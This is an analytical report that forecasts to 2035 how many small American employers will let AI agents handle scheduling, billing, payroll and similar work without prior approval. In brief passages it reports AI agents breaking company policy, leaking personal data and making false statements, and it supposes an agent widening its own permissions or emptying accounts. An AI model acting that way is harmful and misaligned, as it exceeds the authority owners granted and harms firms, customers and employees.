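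On this view, small firms would quickly get agents inside ordinary software, but for years the agents would prepare work for people to approve. Owners would extend an agent's authority one function at a time, as banks change their rules and insurers gather claims data. The natural precedent would be payroll outsourcing, which took decades to reach about half of employers.

The argument is weaker in one respect for small firms, because they can authorize an agent more easily. The owner of a plumbing firm can let an agent pay bills by changing a setting, while a company with 5,000 employees may first need a committee, a pilot and a new job description.

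### The case for fast diffusion

Unlike earlier technologies, an agent can do some of the work of installing itself. It could read two years of the plumbing firm's bills, identify which supplier sends every bill twice, connect the accounting program to the calendar and test itself on last year's payments. If agents take over this work, small firms could gain the most, because they have no IT department to do it now.

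In the earlier cost example, the firm needed about 58 bills a month for its agent to pay for itself. If the agent did three-quarters of the $2,400 setup, that number would fall to about 36, and agents would make financial sense for many firms that are too small today. Better models would then speed up adoption in two ways, by making fewer errors and by needing less help to get started.

On this view, firms will give agents authority at least as fast as they have adopted AI, and established firms will keep up with new ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that forecasters published in 2025, describes the kind of world in which this view would be most plausible. Todd reports that events have so far moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, although the comparison mostly concerns AI companies and their models.

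But an agent can adapt only to the systems it is allowed to use. It can't change a bank's rule against payments by outside agents, and it shouldn't widen its own permissions. It also can't make an owner comfortable with emails she hasn't read. OpenAI's decision to pay local experts up to $8,000 a month to visit businesses suggests that even a leading developer doesn't yet expect its product to do all of the setup.

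### Evidence that would separate the two

The share of firms at level 3 or above would help settle the argument better than growth in AI use, since both sides can accept that chatbots spread quickly. But this would require better data. If the share starts at 2%, it would reach 2.7% by late 2028 at the pace of cloud services and 5.5% at the pace of AI use. Today's estimate ranges from 1% to 5%, so a forecaster using the same methods in 2028 couldn't tell which pace the share had followed. Each of the Census Bureau's surveys gets about 20,000 responses, easily enough to distinguish the two if the Bureau asked about approval.

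Comparing new firms with old ones would provide an earlier test of whether reorganizing work is the main obstacle. If it is, a plumbing business that opens in 2027 should delegate far more than one that opened in 2007, because it has nothing to reorganize. If agents handle the adaptation, the difference should be small. Old and new firms began paying for AI at about the same time, but this doesn't show which explanation is right for agents, because a chatbot subscription requires no reorganization.

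Researchers could also measure how long firms keep requiring a person to approve an agent's actions after installing it. Those who predict fast delegation would expect that period to shrink with each generation of models. If it stays at a year or more while agents' error rates fall, something other than the technology is keeping owners from delegating.

One of two relevant open forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. If either does so in 2027, at least one slow-moving institution will have adapted sooner than people who expect slow adoption would predict.

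The other is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for a customer, without a new model. If the plumbing firm's agent got 1% of bills wrong instead of 2%, the firm would earn only $48 a month more by checking every bill than by checking none. An owner with other uses for the time might stop checking.

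## Which obstacle holds each function back, and a forecast to 2035

By the end of 2027, about 2% of small American employers will probably have an agent that completes most of the work in at least one function without prior approval. The share should reach about 8% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2035. Only about 5% will have delegated three functions by then, including one that moves money. Agents' mistakes are probably the most important obstacle, because reducing them would also make owners more willing to delegate and losses easier to insure. Liability alone holds back few functions other than payroll.

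### Four conditions for each function

A firm is ready to delegate a function when four conditions hold. The agent must have access, meaning that it can read the records and that the software, the bank and the suppliers let it act. Its errors must be rare enough that checking every action costs more than it saves. The firm must be able to survive the worst likely loss or have insurance for it. And the owner must be willing to let the agent act without asking first.

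If the conditions are independent, the share of firms that are ready is the product of the shares that meet each condition. For scheduling, the estimates below give 25% × 40% × 90% × 30%, or 2.7%.

| Function | Access | Few errors | Bearable loss | Willing owner | Ready | Binding condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer replies | 35% | 25% | 70% | 20% | 1.2% | Willingness |
| Scheduling | 25% | 40% | 90% | 30% | 2.7% | Access |
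| Invoicing | 25% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 1.8% | Access |
| Paying bills | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.2% | Access |
| Purchasing | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.2% | Access |
| Pricing | 25% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0.3% | Willingness |
| Bookkeeping | 35% | 10% | 60% | 35% | 0.7% | Errors |
| Payroll | 35% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 0.2% | Loss |

These shares are judgements for late 2026, because no survey measures them for small American employers. Any of them could be wrong by a factor of two. The binding condition is the one the fewest firms meet.

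Scheduling and invoicing depend on records that many firms don't keep in a usable form. If the plumbing firm writes Tuesday's jobs on a whiteboard, an agent can't see which plumber is free, and it can't send an invoice until someone records what the plumber did. Trades like this have also been slower to adopt AI in general. According to the ONS, 13% of British construction businesses used AI in June 2026, compared with 58% in information and communication.

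For bills and purchasing, the records are often good enough, but the agent may not be able to pay or place orders. Four of the largest American banks don't let outside agents move money, and many local suppliers still take orders by phone or over the counter.

Reluctance to delegate is the main obstacle for customer replies and pricing, judging by the students who regretted an unapproved email and the Airbnb hosts who declined a free pricing tool. Bookkeeping needs the lowest error rate because mistakes carry forward into later months.

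Payroll has the largest potential loss relative to firm size, because one bad run affects every employee and the firm still owes the wages and taxes. Intuit told investors in November 2025 that its payroll agent collects hours from employees, looks for anomalies, and texts the customer a draft to approve. The agent does most of the work but stays at level 2.

Together, the estimates imply about seven ready functions for every 100 firms. Since only about 1% of firms pass the one-function test today, firms have probably delegated one or two of those seven. Some of the estimates may be too generous, and firms also take time to act. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 71% of British businesses that had adopted AI tools had considered doing so for about a year first.

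### What happens if one obstacle disappears

Setting one column of the table to 100% shows how much that condition holds delegation back. For example, if every owner were willing, the share of firms ready to delegate customer replies would rise from 1.2% to 6.1%. Adding up the results for all functions gives the following totals.

| Obstacle removed | Ready functions per 100 firms, all eight | Bills, purchasing and payroll only |
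|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Access | 29 | 4.6 |
| Errors | 29 | 2.9 |
| Loss | 11 | 2.3 |
| Willingness | 29 | 3.1 |

Access, errors and willingness are practically tied, since removing any one of them would roughly quadruple the total. Changing a single guess would reorder them. For example, access would fall to third place if 35% of firms had accessible schedules instead of 25%.

Liability's last place is more certain. Removing the risk of a large loss raises the total by only 50%. Even if every figure in the loss column were half as large, removing that obstacle would triple the total, which is still a smaller increase than removing any other obstacle would bring.

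The top three are no longer tied once the conditions can affect each other. People who see an algorithm make a mistake tend to trust it less, and insurers charge less when claims are rare, so more reliable agents would also raise willingness and reduce losses. If eliminating the error problem also made owners 50% more willing, the total would rise sixfold instead of fourfold. Better access has a smaller effect on the other conditions, because connecting the bank account lets an agent pay bills but gives the owner no new reason to trust it.

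Access is clearly the biggest obstacle for the three functions that move money. Even a perfect agent can't pay a bill through a bank that blocks it. Better models will therefore matter less to the three-function question than to the one-function question, at least until banks change their rules.

### Comparisons that test the ranking

If access is the main obstacle, new firms should delegate much more than established ones. JPMorganChase's payment records can't show whether they do, because the records cover subscriptions, which require much less access than agents do.

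McElheran, of the University of Toronto, reports that among dynamic young firms, early AI use was highest where owners were younger, more educated and more experienced, and was also more common in firms with venture capital. These findings concern an older generation of AI, but they suggest that adoption depends on the owner as well as the software.

An agent has to read the same document correctly whether it tracks a bill or pays it, but the stakes are much higher when it pays. In the PYMNTS survey, about 1.5 times as many businesses wanted AI to track bills as to pay them. In the model, removing the risk of loss raises readiness by the same ratio. The match is partly luck, because the survey measured what businesses want rather than what they are ready for, but it gives no sign that the model badly understates the effect of high stakes.

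Products also differ in whether they allow an agent to act alone. Aion's finance agent connects to QuickBooks, Xero and NetSuite, according to AI AdValorem, so it can reach many firms' records. But Aion requires a person to approve every payment, so a customer would still be at level 2 even with a perfect agent, full insurance and complete trust. Google's bidding software needs no such approval, and most of Google's advertisers use it. The two products differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of approval, but a vendor's rules can clearly limit delegation whatever the owner prefers.

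### What businesses report

No study cited here varied an agent's price, accuracy or insurance cover and then measured how many small firms let it act without their approval. Such an experiment would test the ranking directly, and a software company could run one by offering a random group of customers a refund for any wrong payment the agent makes.

The most useful survey of what holds small employers back is the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), which covers 6,525 businesses with up to 499 employees that responded in autumn 2025. Among firms using AI, the most common challenges were accuracy (46%) and adapting tools to the business (43%). Firms planning to use AI within a year cited finding suitable tools (54%) and the time needed for setup or training (37%).

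The main obstacle therefore seems to change as a firm gains experience. At first the firm struggles to find and set up a tool, and once it has output to check, it worries most about accuracy. If so, access will matter less and errors will matter more as software companies build agents into their products.

A third of the businesses surveyed had no plans to use AI. Of these, 30% (about 10% of all the businesses) said they preferred not to. More than half of the firms without plans said AI didn't apply to them. The Australian government's *AI adoption insights* attributes similar answers mostly to a lack of relatable examples, and reports that 19% of small and medium-sized firms don't know how to use AI in their business.

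TechInformed's *SMBs test AI agents before ROI is proven, Upwork finds* reports a survey of 195 leaders of American companies with 10 to 99 employees. In it, 62% were very or extremely confident about handing high-stakes tasks to agents, which suggests that the willingness figures above are much too low. But these companies are larger than most small employers and come from five broad industry groups that don't include construction. Leaders who are confident in an agent may also still want to approve its actions. Even in this survey, 49% named data privacy and security as a barrier.

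Evidence about withdrawn agents comes mainly from larger companies. Sinch (2026), which sells customer messaging services, surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers in 10 countries. Of the organizations that had deployed a customer-facing agent, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back because of what Sinch calls a governance failure. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) attributes 31 of those 74 percentage points to leaked personal data, 21 to false statements or risk to the brand, and 17 to the inability to trace what had happened.

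These answers support putting errors high on the list, but the question covered only failures of this kind. A company that withdrew an agent because it cost too much could not say so. Many companies may also have fixed the problem and switched the agent back on.

Small firms can also stop using AI. In a survey of 1,500 owners by the insurer NEXT, the share using AI fell from 42% in 2024 to 28% in April 2025, and KVIA's *Small business AI adoption declines to just 28%* points to cost and complexity. OECD figures rose over roughly the same period, so NEXT may have reached different owners, but a national total can also grow while many firms stop using AI.

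### Three ways to project the share

The forecast for one function starts from today's estimate of 1%, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 2.5%. That estimate could be too low. Bluehost found that 16% of the 350 owners it surveyed had deployed an agent, compared with the estimate of about 6% for small employers generally. If 16% were right and the same proportion of agent users passed the one-function test, today's share would be nearly 3%. But Bluehost's sample may not be representative.

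If delegation spreads as fast as cloud services did, at a logistic rate of 0.149 a year, the share of firms that delegate would grow from 1% to 3.7% in 2035. At 1%, the ratio of firms that delegate to firms that don't is 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and nine years of growth would multiply it by e^(0.149 × 9), or 3.8.

**The pace of AI use.** AI use among small firms in OECD countries grew at a rate of 0.52 a year. The rate in Britain was similar, at 0.50, with ONS reporting that AI use among businesses with at least 10 employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. At 0.52 a year, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows 108-fold in nine years, which takes the share from about 1% to 52%.

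Delegation could easily grow more slowly than that. The share of British firms using AI nearly tripled, but the average number of AI technologies per firm using AI rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and just 10% of these firms said they used AI extensively.

The projection for agents inside existing software multiplies the share of firms whose software includes a capable agent, the share of those firms that use it, and the share of firms using it that let it complete most of a function without approval.

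| | Agent available | Firms that use it | Users that delegate most of a function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 40% | 15% | 17% | 1.0% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 20% | 20% | 2.2% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 40% | 35% | 10.5% |
| End of 2035 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 38% |

Availability is the easiest of the three to predict, because a few software companies control it. *QuickBooks Can Now Use AI to Handle More of Your Bookkeeping* (Quintet, 2026) reports that Intuit began extending its AI features to Canada and other countries in October. The share of firms that use the agents is less certain. By November 2025, 2.8 million Intuit customers were using its agents, which would be 40% of QuickBooks' 7 million business users if they all came from that group. But many of these customers have no employees or are outside the United States, and some may only let an agent draft reminders.

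The share of users that delegate is the weakest input. Raising it from 17% today to 60% in 2035 assumes that agents become far more reliable and that many owners switch off approvals as they gain experience, as some programmers have.

### The two forecasts

The share of firms that meet the three-function test today might be 0.05%, or one in 20 of the firms that already delegate one function, but this is little more than a guess. The same two growth rates apply. For agents in existing software, the assumed share of firms delegating one function that will also meet the three-function test is 6% in 2027, 10% in 2030 and 25% in 2035.

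| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At least one function** | | | |
| Pace of cloud software | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Pace of AI use | 1.7% | 7.5% | 52% |
| Agents in existing software | 2.2% | 10.5% | 38% |
| Central estimate | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| 80% range | 0.7% to 5% | 2% to 20% | 6% to 65% |
| **Three functions, one of which moves money** | | | |
| Pace of cloud software | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0.2% |
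| Pace of AI use | 0.08% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Agents in existing software | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| Central estimate | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 80% range | 0.02% to 0.4% | 0.1% to 2.5% | 0.7% to 18% |

The central estimates are the rounded middle projections, except for one function in 2035. Its middle projection is 38%, but adoption could level off early, as online selling did. If the ceiling were 25%, adoption growing at the pace of AI use would reach only 20% by 2035. Giving that outcome a 40% chance lowers the estimate to about 31%, which rounds to 30%.

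An 80% range should contain the true share four times out of five. If today's share is really 0.5% and grows at the pace of cloud software, it will be 0.9% in 2030 and 1.9% in 2035. If it is 2.5% and grows at the pace of AI use, it will be 17% in 2030 and 73% in 2035. Each case combines an unlikely starting share with an extreme growth rate, so the ranges mostly stop short of these figures. The upper limits for 2027 and 2030 are slightly higher than this method gives, because a large software company could switch on agents for many firms at once.

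With about 6 million small employers, the central estimates for one function amount to roughly 120,000 firms in 2027, 480,000 in 2030 and 1.8 million in 2035. The 2035 estimate is 30% of small employers, so most would still approve the bulk of their agents' work or not use agents at all.

### When each function is likely to change

| Function | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
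| Scheduling | 0.9% | 4% | 17% |
| Customer replies | 0.7% | 3% | 15% |
| Invoicing | 0.4% | 2% | 12% |
| Bookkeeping | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Paying bills | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Pricing | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Purchasing | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Payroll | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |

These are central estimates of the share of small employers whose agent completes most of the given function without approval. They add up to more than the one-function forecast because some firms will delegate several functions. Their ranges are proportionally at least as wide as those for the overall forecasts.

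Scheduling is an example of how these numbers follow from the four conditions. By 2030, 50% of firms might have access to an agent, 70% might find its error rate low enough, 90% might be able to bear the losses, and 40% might be willing to delegate. Multiplying these shares gives 12.6% of firms ready. If a third of them have acted by then, about 4% will have delegated scheduling. By 2035, the four shares might be 80%, 90%, 95% and 50%, which makes 34% of firms ready. If half of them have acted, 17% will have delegated scheduling.

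For paying bills, the same calculation starts with much less access. In 2030, shares of 30%, 60%, 55% and 25% would mean only 2.5% of firms were ready to delegate, and perhaps a sixth of those, or about 0.4% of all firms, would have done so. In 2035, shares of 60%, 85%, 75% and 40% would mean 15% were ready, and if a third of those delegated, the total would be 5% of all firms. Most of that growth depends on banks and payment services accepting agents.

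Delegation of payroll to agents stays low because an agent would save relatively little for the roughly half of employers that already pay a company to run it. The payroll company may use agents for its own work, but that counts here as delegation by the small firm only if the agent acts for the firm without approval.

The forecast for pricing is the least certain. A plumber may never want an agent to choose the price of a boiler, but might let it vary the call-out fee within set limits. If owners count that as setting prices, the share of businesses that delegate pricing could be several times higher than forecast.

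### What would make the forecast too slow

Delegation would spread faster if agents' error rates fell below the checking threshold for most office tasks within a year or two. This is possible even on the pessimistic estimates of their reliability, because the length of task that agents can finish has been growing about tenfold a year. In the model, eliminating errors without changing anything else would quadruple the number of functions ready to delegate.

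A guarantee from software suppliers could have a larger effect on payments. If an accounting software supplier refunded every wrong payment, the owner would have much less reason to care about the agent's error rate or the size of the loss. Removing both obstacles would raise the share of firms ready to delegate bills from 0.2% to 2%, even if the agent did not improve. The supplier would have to pay for the errors, so it would probably offer the guarantee only once errors were rare.

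Default settings could produce the most sudden change. Suppose 30% of small employers use the same accounting program, and it starts sending routine invoices without approval unless the owner turns the setting off. If a fifth of those firms leave it on, 6% of all small employers would pass the one-function test within a month or two, which alone is above the range for 2027.

### What would make it too fast

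A costly public failure could make owners restore approvals they had removed. Larger companies have recently become more cautious, though no single event explains the change. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys of VentureBeat readers at companies that use autonomous agents. The share who expected to keep human approval of software changes for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The August survey had only 140 respondents, and different people answered each time, but the share also rose among those who make final purchasing decisions.

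Smaller failures are already common and haven't stopped companies from buying agents. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 31% of 685 chief information officers polled in eight countries had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. Small firms would probably change their behaviour only after something much worse, such as one accounting agent emptying thousands of accounts on the same day. A single fault could do that because many small firms share a few suppliers.

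Insurers could also withdraw cover faster than specialist policies replace it. If that halved the share of firms able to bear the worst loss, it would halve the number of ready functions. The effect would probably be smaller for scheduling, where few owners would think to check their policy, and larger for payments and payroll.

A low ceiling would be harder to detect early. If delegation spread at the same pace as AI use, a ceiling of 25% would put the share of firms delegating at 6.3% in 2030, compared with 7.5% if every firm eventually delegated. A survey of ordinary size could not distinguish the two. By 2035, the shares would be 20% and 52%.
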